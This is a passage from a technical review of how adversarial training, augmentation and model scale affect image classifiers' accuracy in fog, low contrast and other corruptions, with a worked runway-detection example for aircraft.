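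Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training improves average robustness across all corruptions. Ford and colleagues found a gain on CIFAR-10, whereas *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training can strongly reduce robustness on ImageNet. But both studies found the worst losses in fog and at low contrast, and *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) also notes a drop at low contrast for networks trained with projected gradient descent. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established for fog and low contrast than for the average.

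Testing on compressed images can hide the loss. When Ford and colleagues added fog to ImageNet images in memory, noise training lowered accuracy from 60.0% to 54.0%. On the published JPEG files with the same fog, the two networks scored 52.4% and 52.3%, because compression had lowered the ordinary network's accuracy more than the noise-trained network's.

### The frequency explanation

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from low-frequency ones, in which brightness changes slowly across the whole frame, to high-frequency ones, in which it alternates between neighbouring pixels. Yin and colleagues proposed that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore high-frequency patterns and rely more on low-frequency ones. The network then copes better with noise, which disturbs fine detail, but worse with fog, which disturbs the gradual changes it relies on.

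One study first measured which frequencies each corruption alters. For each CIFAR-10 validation image, it subtracted the clean version from the corrupted one, applied a Fourier transform to the difference, and averaged the strength at each frequency over all images. Gaussian noise was equally strong at every frequency. Fog and low contrast mostly changed the low frequencies, where natural images also have most of their strength.

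For contrast, this follows from simple algebra. Reducing the contrast of an image X to a fraction t moves every pixel towards the mean brightness m:

$$C(X) = m + t\,(X-m), \qquad C(X) - X = -(1-t)\,(X-m)$$

The change is a faint negative of the image itself, so it has the same mix of frequencies as the image.

A network can learn from low or high image frequencies alone. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on heavily filtered images. Accuracy was still above 30% with only low frequencies, when the images looked like blobs of colour, and above 50% with only high frequencies, when they looked almost blank to a person. The training method can therefore influence which frequencies a network uses.

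#### The Fourier heat map

To find out which frequencies a trained network is sensitive to, Yin and colleagues added one wave pattern at a time to the test images. Let U be a single wave pattern, scaled so that its ℓ2 length is 1. The altered image is:

$$\tilde{X} = X + r\,v\,U$$

Here v is the strength of the wave, set to 4 for CIFAR-10, and r is randomly +1 or −1. The grid has one cell for each wave pattern, coloured by the network's error rate on 1,000 test images with that wave applied. The lowest frequencies are at the centre and the highest at the edges.

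The ordinary network had high error rates at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation greatly reduced the errors at higher frequencies, but they also shrank the small low-frequency region where the error rate had been low. Yin and colleagues describe this loss as subtle but distinct.

*Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021) applied the same kind of map to smoothed classifiers, which come with a mathematical certificate of robustness to small attacks. The average certified radius after adding each wave was large for high-frequency waves but always below 0.3 for low and middle frequencies, with all three training methods tested. Certified classifiers can thus have the same weakness.

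#### Filtered noise and filtered images

A single wave is an artificial disturbance, so Yin and colleagues also used Gaussian noise restricted to low or high frequencies. They removed all frequencies outside a square around either the lowest or the highest frequency and scaled the rest to an ℓ2 norm of 8. With low-frequency noise from a square three cells wide, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the adversarially trained and noise-trained networks. With high-frequency noise, the other two did far better than the ordinary network.

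Another experiment changed the frequencies available to a network without any adversarial training. The researchers placed a fixed filter in front of an otherwise ordinary ImageNet classifier. A low-pass filter removes the finest detail, and a high-pass filter removes the most gradual changes. The resulting accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Test images | No filter | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
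|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 40.3 | 64.6 |
| Low contrast | 44.5 | 34.7 | 49.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 49.0 | 39.8 |
| Pixelation | 58.3 | 67.9 | 52.4 |

Like adversarial training, the low-pass filter raised accuracy under noise and pixelation but lowered it by 17 points in fog. The high-pass filter had the opposite effect. This is good evidence for the frequency explanation, because only the filter changed. The result was less clear on CIFAR-10, where the high-pass filter lowered accuracy in fog from 90.0% to 88.1%, though it lowered accuracy far more under noise.

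#### The fitted relation

Yin and colleagues then tested whether frequency predicts the effect of training across all the corruptions. For each corruption C, they calculated the share of its energy at high frequencies:

$$h(C) = \frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2}$$

H is a high-pass filter, so the numerator includes only the rapidly varying part of the change. They averaged this share over the validation images and all five severities. For each training method, they plotted the change in accuracy, relative to the ordinary network, against h and fitted a straight line.

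For adversarial training, the line rises from accuracy losses at low h to gains at high h. Gaussian augmentation and the low-pass filter gave the same pattern. Individual corruptions can depart from this tendency. For example, adversarial training raised accuracy by 23 points under frosted-glass blur but left it almost unchanged under motion blur, though both remove fine detail.

### Where the frequency explanation fails

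If a network is weak in fog because it is sensitive to low-frequency changes, training it on low-frequency noise should help. Yin and colleagues tested this with "fog noise". They set the strength of each wave pattern in the noise at random, with a typical value equal to its strength in the fog corruption, so that fog noise and fog have the same spectrum by their measure.

| Fog severity | Ordinary training | Training on fog noise |
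|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1 | 90.9 |
| 2 | 94.8 | 87.3 |
| 3 | 94.0 | 81.2 |
| 4 | 90.7 | 71.8 |
| 5 | 74.3 | 46.3 |

Training on fog noise lowered accuracy at every severity, by 28 points at the highest. At that severity, the network did about as badly as Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained one. Yet its heat map showed it had become more robust to individual low-frequency waves. A network's sensitivity to low-frequency waves therefore does not determine how accurate it is in fog.

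Yin and colleagues suggest that the reason is that natural images hold most of their information at low frequencies. A network can therefore learn to ignore high-frequency detail without losing much information, but it can't ignore low-frequency content in the same way. Another likely reason is that the spectrum records only the average strength of each wave. Fog weakens the edges in a scene, whereas fog noise adds random patterns and leaves the edges at full strength. Training on those patterns may even teach the network to disregard faint variations, which are all that remains of the scene in dense fog.

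The results of Chan and colleagues also suggest that frequency is only part of the explanation. They gave each corruption a score for how far its changes lie towards low frequencies, and the four highest-scoring corruptions were these:

| Test images | Low-frequency score | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 12.9 | 86.2 | 56.4 | 29.9 |
| Colour saturation | 12.3 | 89.3 | 76.3 | 13.0 |
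| Low contrast | 12.1 | 75.1 | 41.2 | 33.9 |
| Brightness | 12.0 | 91.6 | 76.0 | 15.6 |
| Clean | | 93.1 | 79.3 | 13.8 |

Contrast and brightness have nearly the same score, but the loss at low contrast was more than twice the loss under changed brightness, which was close to the loss on clean images. Brightening an image adds a similar amount to neighbouring pixels, so it mostly preserves the differences between them. Fog and low contrast shrink those differences, which suggests that the adversarially trained network struggles mainly with faint edges rather than with low-frequency changes in general.

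Chan and colleagues also altered a network's use of frequencies directly. During training, they calculated how strongly each pixel affected the loss, which gives a map of the pixels that matter for each image. They then added a term to the training objective that pushed the map towards either low or high frequencies. They applied this to a network with single-step adversarial training:

| Test images | Pushed towards high frequencies | No push | Pushed towards low frequencies |
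|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 67.2 | 63.0 | 56.6 |
| Low contrast | 50.9 | 44.1 | 42.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 62.9 | 69.4 | 76.6 |

The direction of every change fits the frequency explanation, but the four-point gain in fog is no larger than the variation between training runs, and 67.2% is still far below the ordinary network's 86.2%. The push towards low frequencies also raised the network's accuracy under a 50-step attack from almost zero to 46.3%. The lower accuracy in fog could therefore come from the added resistance to attacks, from the shift in frequencies or from both.

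*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. It measured each network's low-frequency bias by its accuracy on images with only the lowest 10% to 40% of frequencies left. Across all 48 networks, this bias correlated with adversarial robustness but had no meaningful correlation with accuracy on corrupted images. Among the adversarially trained networks, a stronger low-frequency bias went with lower accuracy on both clean and corrupted images. Those networks differed only in the norm and radius of the attacks used in training, so the radius could explain both the stronger bias and the lower accuracy. Frequency bias therefore helps describe what adversarial training does, but it is not enough to predict a network's accuracy in fog.

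### An illustration with a runway edge

A simple calculation with invented values illustrates how training against small pixel changes could make a network miss a runway in fog.

The usual model of an image taken through fog or haze is:

$$I = Jt + A(1-t)$$

J is the brightness a surface would have in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, and t is the transmission, the fraction of the surface's light that reaches the camera. The transmission is 1 in clear air and 0 when the camera records only fog.

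Now consider the edge between a runway and the darker grass beside it. Both surfaces are at nearly the same distance, so they have the same t. Subtracting one brightness from the other removes the fog term:

$$I_1 - I_2 = t\,(J_1 - J_2)$$

Fog therefore multiplies the contrast of the edge by t. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, an edge with a contrast of 0.3 in clear air has a contrast of 0.06 when t is 0.2.

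An ℓ∞ attacker can hide an edge by darkening the bright side by ε and lightening the dark side by ε, which removes up to 2ε of contrast. The attacker can also draw a false edge of the same strength across a uniform surface. Edges fainter than 2ε are therefore unreliable evidence during adversarial training, and the network may learn to ignore them.

Suppose that it does. The runway edge is lost when fog reduces its contrast from 0.3 to 2ε, which happens at t = 2ε/0.3. To turn this into a distance, let V be the visibility, defined as the distance at which contrast falls to 2%. In uniform fog, the transmission at distance d is:

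$$t = \exp(-3.912\,d/V)$$

The constant makes t equal to 0.02 when d = V. Solving for the distance at which an edge of clear-air contrast c is lost gives:

$$\frac{d}{V} = \frac{\ln(c/2\varepsilon)}{3.912}$$

For the runway edge, the results are:

| Perturbation radius ε | Strongest edge an attacker can erase | Transmission at which the runway edge is lost | Distance as a share of visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
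| 8/255 | 0.063 | 0.21 | 40% |
| 1/255 | 0.0078 | 0.026 | 93% |

If the visibility is 1,000 metres, the network trained at 8/255 could first use the edge from 400 metres away, and the one trained at 1/255 from about 930 metres. At an approach speed of 70 metres per second, the second network could use the edge between seven and eight seconds earlier. Fainter features would be usable only from closer. The first network would lose a worn marking with a contrast of 0.1 beyond about 120 metres, and the second beyond about 650 metres.

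#### Evidence for the assumption

The calculation assumes that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore faint edges. The adversarially trained network for handwritten digits does something close to this by reducing pixels to black or white. Mądry and colleagues found that its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each of which thresholded the pixel values.

Networks for colour photographs show signs of similar filtering. *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) compared 71 publicly available robust networks with ordinary networks of the same designs. The first layer of the robust networks consistently formed filters that can partly remove perturbations. Filters that remove small perturbations could also remove equally weak real edges, though the study did not test this in fog.

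*On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) trained separate networks on images with half, normal and double contrast. The networks were about equally accurate on unaltered images, but adversarial robustness mostly increased with contrast. Pixel values differ less in a low-contrast image, so an attacker with a fixed perturbation limit ε can erase more of the differences between them.

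#### What the calculation leaves out

Real networks probably have no sharp cutoff at 2ε. An attack can remove most of the contrast from an edge slightly above that level, so the network might give such edges less weight too. It might also measure an edge's contrast relative to that of the whole image, and so could use fainter edges in fog than in clear air. Other runway features, such as lights and bright painted markings, might remain visible when the edge does not.

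The camera model is also too simple. The fog equation describes light intensity, but cameras usually store brightness on a curved scale, and automatic exposure can change the contrast of the stored image. Sensor noise also limits how faint a detectable edge can be, so even a network without adversarial training could lose the runway at less than 93% of the visibility distance. Real fog varies with height and scatters light between neighbouring parts of the image, which blurs edges as well as fading them. At long range, the runway may be only a few pixels wide. The two percentages therefore show how strongly the radius could matter, but they are not detection distances for a real aircraft.

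### Training methods that help in fog

Adversarial training and added noise both reduce accuracy in fog, so Yin and colleagues looked for a method that improves robustness at all frequencies. They tested AutoAugment, which trains a network on a varied mix of image transformations that an automated search chose to maximize accuracy on clean images. They removed its brightness and contrast operations because the test includes those two corruptions.

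| CIFAR-10 test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Low contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| **Average over corruptions** | **77.3** | **81.0** | **86.1** |

AutoAugment had the best accuracy in fog, at low contrast and on average, and it did not reduce accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training was more accurate under shot noise. On ImageNet, AutoAugment raised accuracy from 57.2% to 65.3% in fog and from 44.5% to 56.6% at low contrast.

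Some of this gain may come from training on changes similar to those in the test. Yin and colleagues removed some operations, but the AutoAugment family includes others that alter contrast, such as stretching an image's brightness values to fill the full range. This similarity would be a flaw in a test of unforeseen degradation, but it matters less for aircraft because their designers know to expect fog.

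Training on a variety of corruptions may barely improve accuracy on a new one. Yin and colleagues also trained networks on all the available corruptions except the one used for testing, which raised accuracy from 82.3% to 90.2% at low contrast but only from 90.0% to 90.6% in fog.

The blending method AugMix also avoids the trade-off. *AugMix* (2019) shows in a Fourier heat map that the ordinary network's error rate exceeds 80% at high frequencies. The AugMix network is much more robust than the ordinary one at middle and high frequencies and just as robust at low ones.

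#### Networks that specialize by frequency

Saikia and colleagues combined two networks because one may not be best for corruptions at every frequency. They trained the first for high-frequency corruptions, using noise, blur and a penalty on rapid variation in the output of its first layer. They trained the second for low-frequency corruptions, using images with altered contrast. The system averages the two networks' predictions.

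The contrast training helped with fog, frost and changed brightness as well as low contrast, without increasing the error rate on clean images. Training on fog noise had failed, so the type of low-frequency change evidently matters. Altered contrast, unlike fog noise, fades a scene much as fog does.

Most of the benefit in fog came from varied training images, and specialization added little. An ordinary ResNet-50 had an error score of 66 in fog, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100. Training with AugMix and DeepAugment, which distorts images by passing them through randomly altered image-processing networks, reduced the score to 54. The specialized pair and two unspecialized networks both reached 53. At low contrast, the specialized pair did much better, scoring 35 compared with 46 for the two unspecialized networks.

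The pair also had the lowest error rate on photographs of road traffic in real fog, at 17.7%, compared with 26.3% for standard training and 19.0% for the two unspecialized networks. In an object detector, which has to find objects in the full scene, the pair did no better than a single network trained with AugMix and DeepAugment. Both had an average precision of 24.9 in fog, and the single network needs about half the computation. The detector result is more relevant to a runway system, which also has to locate its target.

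Another method, from Guo and Ouyang's *Robust Learning with Frequency Domain Regularization* (2020), lets a single network learn which frequencies to block in each of its layers. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 85.1% to 86.8% in fog and from 70.9% to 73.4% at low contrast.

Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied tasks that depend on texture, such as recognizing types of ground. Networks with ordinary training relied heavily on a few low-frequency patterns, such as shading, and even the mildest simulated fog reduced their accuracy by as much as 70%. Removing the lowest frequencies from both training and test images improved accuracy in fog by up to 40%. It made little difference on CIFAR-10, where the shape of an object matters more. A runway has a distinctive shape, so a runway detector might also gain little, while a system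 that classifies terrain from the air might gain more.

None of these methods can replace adversarial training where attacks are a concern. Chan and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network trained with their frequency term but without adversarial examples classified no images correctly under the 50-step attack. AutoAugment and the specialized pair were designed for accuracy on clean or naturally degraded images, and their good results in fog don't show how they would perform against an attacker.

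## How the size of the training perturbation changes the result

Kireev and colleagues found that much of the disagreement about whether adversarial training improves average accuracy on corrupted images comes from the perturbation radius used in training. Most earlier studies tested publicly available, adversarially trained networks on corrupted images without adjusting the radius.

Kireev and colleagues trained a series of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, each with a different ℓ∞ radius. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy was 74.6% with ordinary training, 82.7% at a radius of 1/255 and 73.8% at 8/255, the usual radius in attack benchmarks. A researcher who tried only 8/255 would conclude that adversarial training slightly reduces accuracy and would miss the eight-point gain at 1/255.

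Their explanation is that a large radius lowers accuracy on clean images too much, and accuracy on corrupted images falls with it. At a radius of 1/255, clean accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 93.3%.

The radius does not explain all of the disagreement. At 8/255, Ford and colleagues found a gain of nearly five points with a larger network, while Kireev and colleagues found a loss of about one point. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to the network and the training settings. Studies also differ in what they measure. Hendrycks and Dietterich reported early on that an ℓ∞ defence helped, but they tested how stable a network's predictions are under slight changes to an image, which is separate from their main corruption benchmark. Some papers also use "adversarial training" to mean a different method. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026)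 uses it for fine-tuning on blurred and otherwise corrupted images, with no attacker choosing the changes.

### The best radius for each degradation

Training with ℓ2 attacks worked slightly better than with ℓ∞ attacks. Average accuracy peaked at 83.4% with a radius of 0.1, a fifth of the usual benchmark radius. The best radius varied widely between corruptions, as these accuracies in per cent show:

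| Degradation | Ordinary training | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| JPEG compression | 79.3 | 86.0 | 89.9 | 90.2 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
| Frost | 80.6 | 84.4 | 87.5 | 86.9 | 79.7 | 71.5 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 93.2 | 93.0 | 92.0 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Low contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 65.9 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
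| **Average over 15 types** | **74.6** | **78.2** | **81.9** | **83.4** | **79.4** | **73.7** |

For fog, low contrast and changed brightness, the best radius is zero, that is, ordinary training. A smaller radius reduces the drop in accuracy but does not remove it. At a radius of 0.1, the adversarially trained network was less accurate than the ordinary one by 11 points in fog, 13 points at low contrast and about one point under changed brightness.

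Accuracy at low contrast fell by four points even when the training perturbation had an ℓ2 limit of only 0.01. An attacker with that limit who changed only 100 pixel values could move each by 0.001, a quarter of one grey level, which is far too little to hide an edge. The runway-edge calculation in the discussion of fog therefore leaves something out, perhaps the network's shift towards low-frequency content. Variation between training runs may also account for part of the drop.

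Kireev and colleagues state that ℓ2 training helps with every group of corruptions, but their detailed results do not quite support this for weather. Accuracy on snow, frost, fog and brightness averages 86.3% for the ordinary network, 87.0% with training at a radius of 0.05, and 85.8% at 0.1. The gains under snow and frost roughly cancel the loss in fog, so a team choosing a radius for the weather its aircraft meet could easily settle on one smaller than 0.1, or decide against adversarial training.

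### How far corruptions lie from clean images

It is odd that such small radii help, because the corruptions change images much more. The mildest one in CIFAR-10-C, defocus blur at the lowest severity, moves an image by an average ℓ2 distance of 0.43, four times the best training radius. The lightest fog moves it by 2.8 and the densest by 10.2, about 100 times that radius.

Adversarial training improves robustness to random corruptions well beyond the training radius, though it adds little resistance to attacks larger than that radius. Kireev and colleagues suggest that the mechanism is similar to what Ford and colleagues described for Gaussian noise, where moving the nearest error farther away also moves errors in typical directions farther away. They add that their setting is more complicated because the corruptions are so varied.

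Distance is also a poor guide to how harmful a corruption is. At the highest severity, the brightness corruption moves an image by 13.0, farther than fog does, but it harms ordinary networks' performance much less. Another measure, learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), runs the clean and corrupted images through a neural network and compares their activations, the intermediate values computed in each layer. By this measure, the strongest fog is 0.33 from the clean image and the strongest brightness change only 0.13.

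Kireev and colleagues therefore tried adversarial training with a limit on LPIPS distance instead of pixel distance. Finding the worst image within this limit is slow because each distance check requires another pass through a network. Their shortcut, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), adds the perturbation directly to the activations in several layers, with a separate ℓ2 limit for each layer, even if no actual image would produce the resulting activations. Training on CIFAR-10 took 1.8 hours, compared with 9.4 hours for an earlier perceptual method, 1.3 for ordinary adversarial training and 0.8 for standard training.

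RLAT raised average accuracy to 84.1%, 0.7 points above ℓ2 training. Its limit on the perturbation better reflects the severity of fog, but accuracy in fog (76.7%) and at low contrast (62.6%) was about a point lower than with ℓ2 training.

### Overfitting to one noise level

Adversarial training at the best radius also beat the simplest form of Gaussian augmentation, which adds noise of the same strength to every training image and reached 80.5% on CIFAR-10-C. This form of augmentation did worse because noise at σ = 0.05 almost always moves a CIFAR-10 image by about the same ℓ2 distance, 2.77. The noisy images therefore lie in a thin shell around each clean image, and low loss in the shell does not guarantee low loss inside it.

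Kireev and colleagues tested this by measuring the loss of trained networks as they increased the noise from zero. For the network trained at σ = 0.05, the loss was lowest at slightly less than 0.05 and rose on both sides, so the network did worse on images with less noise than it had trained on. They call this σ-overfitting. The adversarially trained network did not overfit this way, probably because its perturbations were much smaller.

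Leaving half of the training images clean raised the accuracy of noise training on CIFAR-10-C to 85.0%, above ℓ2 adversarial training, although the comparison favours noise training because the test includes noise. Over the 12 corruptions other than noise, accuracy was 83.9% for half-noisy training, 83.8% for ℓ2 adversarial training and 80.1% for ordinary training. Noise training needs no attack algorithm, so it takes less computation to get a similar result.

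Mixing clean images into the training set had an even stronger effect on larger images. Accuracy on corrupted images was 46.7% when every training image was noisy and 55.2% when half were, though the network trained on the mixture lost almost three points on clean images. That network still overfit somewhat, with a higher loss at σ = 0.2 than at 0.45. Camera noise varies with the light, so a network for aircraft should train on clean images and a range of noise levels rather than on one measured level.

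### Calibration

A network usually gives a confidence with each answer. If it is well calibrated, it is right on about 90% of the images where its confidence is 90%. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of images grouped by confidence. Calibration matters for a landing system that would reject low-confidence detections, because the system would accept an overconfident network's mistakes.

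On CIFAR-10-C, adversarial training reduced calibration error from 16.6% to 10.8% with ℓ∞ attacks and to 10.5% with ℓ2 attacks. On clean images, calibration error rose by about one point, from 2.9%. Calibration error on corrupted images kept falling as the radius grew, but lower calibration error does not always mean a better classifier. A classifier that gave every class the same probability would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell the classes apart.

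Temperature rescaling is a simpler way to get a similar improvement. It divides the network's raw outputs by one constant, chosen here on clean images, which makes an overconfident network less confident. It reduced the ordinary network's error to 11.3%. Rescaling the ℓ2-trained network gave an error of 5.8%, so the two methods work well together on small images.

The calibration benefit of adversarial training mostly disappeared on larger images. On ImageNet-100-C, which has photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, the calibration error was 10.0% with ordinary training, 12.4% with ℓ∞ training and 9.4% with ℓ2 training. After rescaling, the error was almost the same with ordinary training (6.4%) and ℓ2 training (6.5%), but much higher with ℓ∞ training (10.9%).

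### Smaller gains on larger images

Kireev and colleagues used ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet, because searching over many perturbation radii on the full dataset would have taken too much computation. Even with the best radius for each norm, average accuracy on corrupted images rose only from 47.5% to 47.7% with ℓ∞ training and to 48.4% with ℓ2 training. On CIFAR-10, the gains were 8.1 and 8.8 points, respectively.

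The average change was small, but the effect depended on severity. ℓ2 training lowered accuracy from 70.9% to 70.1% at the lowest severity and raised it from 25.4% to 27.9% at the highest. A network that is wrong on 72% of images is no use for landing, so a gain at the highest severity matters less to an aircraft than a gain at lower severities would.

An ℓ2 perturbation of a given size also changes each pixel less in a larger image. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation of 0.1 changes each pixel value by about half a grey level. Over an ImageNet-100 image, which has 49 times as many values, it changes each by less than a tenth of a level. The best radius on ImageNet-100 nevertheless lay between 0.02 and 0.2, and larger perturbations reduced accuracy more than they improved it, so the useful limit did not grow with the image.

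A radius tuned on small images is only a starting point for an aircraft camera. A 1024 × 576 colour frame has 12 times as many values as an ImageNet-100 image, so engineers would have to repeat the search at the resolution their network receives. They should probably expect an average gain closer to one point than to nine. The evidence for this is thin, however, because the two datasets also differ in their classes and difficulty, and none of these experiments varied resolution alone.

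### Separate normalization layers for adversarial images

A method called AdvProp produces larger gains on ImageNet. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) proposes that mixing adversarial and clean images in training disrupts batch normalization layers, which many networks use to rescale intermediate values by their mean and variance over a batch of images. Adversarial images produce values with different means and variances from clean ones, so statistics computed over a mixture fit neither. AdvProp trains on both kinds of image but gives each its own normalization layers, while they share all the other weights. After training, the network uses only the normalization layers for clean images.

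AdvProp trains on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, with separate normalization layers for each. With EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, it raised clean accuracy from 84.5% to 85.2% and lowered the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 59.4 to 52.9, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100. Training on the same mixture with shared normalization layers lowered the error to 56.0, about half of AdvProp's improvement. Xie and colleagues attribute the improvement with shared layers to a stronger network and a maximum perturbation of 4/255, compared with 16/255 in earlier work.

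The best radius depended on the size of the network. The smallest EfficientNet had its highest clean accuracy at a radius of 1/255, and the largest at 4/255 or more. In ResNets, by contrast, adversarial training with shared layers lowered clean accuracy at every network size tested. It lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4.

A later reimplementation in *Fast AdvProp* (2022) improved ResNet-50 by 6.5 points on ImageNet-C. If those points are on the AlexNet scale, the gain is roughly five points of accuracy, well above any gain from adversarial training alone on ImageNet-100.

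On CIFAR-10, Kireev and colleagues found almost no average benefit from the separate layers, with 82.9% for AdvProp and 82.7% for plain ℓ∞ training. They point out that AdvProp can take up to 50% longer to train. But the average again hides the weather:

| CIFAR-10-C test images | Ordinary training | Half-noisy training | ℓ2 adversarial training | RLAT | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 88.5 | 78.7 | 77.5 | 76.7 | 88.2 |
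| Low contrast | 76.4 | 66.3 | 63.5 | 62.6 | 68.6 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 91.2 | 92.0 | 91.5 | 92.8 |
| **Average over 15 types** | **74.6** | **85.0** | **83.4** | **84.1** | **82.9** |

AdvProp had the smallest losses on all three, and in fog it lost almost nothing. The fog figure may be wrong, though. The 15 published accuracies for AdvProp average 83.2%, not 82.9%, so at least one of them is incorrect. If the whole error is in fog, the true fog accuracy is about 83%, still higher than that of the other robust methods in the table.

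Xie and colleagues proposed AdvProp to improve accuracy, not as a defence. The finished network's normalization layers have processed only clean images, so its resistance to attacks would need to be tested separately.

### Combining adversarial training with augmentation

Adversarial training can also add to the gains from varied training images. AugMix, the blending method that did well in fog, reached 86.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C without adversarial training and 88.5% with RLAT. AugMix can also be trained with an extra penalty for giving different predictions on different blends of the same image. With this penalty, it reached 88.6% without RLAT and 89.6% with it. Adding RLAT to DeepAugment raised accuracy from 85.3% to 87.8%.

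Combining adversarial training with AugMix kept more of its benefit on larger images than adversarial training alone did. On ImageNet-100-C, adding RLAT raised AugMix's accuracy from 52.3% to 54.8%, and from 59.3% to 61.1% with the consistency term, though in the second case clean accuracy fell by 1.3 points. Most of the improvement still comes from augmentation. On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix with the consistency term accounts for 14 of the 15 points gained. Kireev and colleagues report the combined results by severity but not by corruption type, so the effect of adding RLAT to AugMix in fog is unknown.

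The adversary can also change the weights of an image-processing network instead of changing pixels directly. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) passes each training image through such a network and searches for small weight changes that make the output hardest to classify. The resulting images can differ from the originals by much more than a pixel limit would allow. Random weight changes did not produce the most robust models. Combined with AugMix and DeepAugment, the adversarial method scored 92.2% on the RobustBench corruption ranking, compared with the top score of 92.8%.

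### The cost to defence against attacks

The training radius that works best for corruptions gives only a weak defence against adversarial attacks. On CIFAR-10 it is an eighth of the benchmark radius for ℓ∞ attacks and a fifth for ℓ2 attacks. Kireev and colleagues confirmed that their networks resisted small ℓ2 attacks much better than an ordinary network, but an attacker can use a larger perturbation.

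Raising the ℓ2 radius from 0.1 to the benchmark value of 0.5 lowered average accuracy on corrupted images by four percentage points and accuracy in fog by 16. With this small network, an aircraft developer who wanted protection at the benchmark radius would have to accept an error rate in fog of more than 38%, compared with under 12% for ordinary training.

### Larger networks and vision transformers

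Larger networks and more training data reduce this conflict. In the RobustBench ranking, a very large Wide ResNet trained on extra images with ℓ2 attacks of radius 0.5 scored 88.2% on CIFAR-10-C, nine points more than the ResNet-18 trained at the same radius. Its clean accuracy was 95.7%, slightly above that of the ordinary network in the ranking. According to Croce and colleagues, it classified 82.3% of images correctly under ℓ2 attacks of that radius. A network with the same architecture but without the extra training data scored 84.9% on corrupted images.

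Networks of this size trained with ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 scored 82.8% with extra data and 76.4% without, compared with 73.5% for ordinary training. So a large radius need not lower the average if the network is big enough to keep its accuracy on clean images. Newer training methods have made less difference. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) compared several adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10-C, and its own method beat standard adversarial training by only 0.57 points.

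Fog remains the exception. Croce and colleagues ran a quick test on 1,000 images in the densest simulated fog. An ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three ℓ∞-trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. One of the three, which had trained on extra unlabelled images, still reached only 31.1%.

On full-size ImageNet photographs, recent results for large radii are mostly unfavourable. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that adversarial training increased the error rate by 54% on clean images and 23% on corrupted images, compared with the standard model. An improved version reduced these increases to 28% and 14%. The standard model did better for most corruption types and severities. In the ImageNet-C results that Croce and colleagues list, an ℓ∞-trained Wide ResNet scored 36.1%, while a smaller, ordinary ResNet-50 scored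 39.5%. DeiT Base scored highest, at 67.6%. It is a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another.

Small radii look more promising for transformers too. *RobustART* (2021) trained the transformer ViT-B/16 with a scheme it calls half adversarial training, at a radius of 0.5/255. Robustness to both attacks and natural corruptions rose, even though the training already included strong augmentation.

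Scale can improve robustness without any norm-bounded adversarial training. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models on six kinds of altered image, including ImageNet-C. They measured how often an alteration made a model misclassify an image it had previously classified correctly. This rate was 13 points lower with each tenfold increase in model size and about three points lower with each tenfold increase in training data. Data quality also mattered, since DINOv2 models, trained on curated images, did better than many models trained on far more data. These results are averages over very different alterations, including geometric masks and artistic renderings, so they do not measure how much scale helps in fog.

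The strongest recent defences have not had a comparable test. Croce and colleagues rank ImageNet networks under ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255. A Swin-L transformer leads with 78.6% accuracy on clean images and 59.7% under attack, compared with 62.6% and 29.2% for a ResNet-50 from 2019. The loss of clean accuracy has become much smaller, but the ranking includes no corruption scores for the Swin, ConvNeXt and ViT models at its top, so it is unclear whether their losses in fog have also shrunk.

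## Night, glare, rain and dirty lenses

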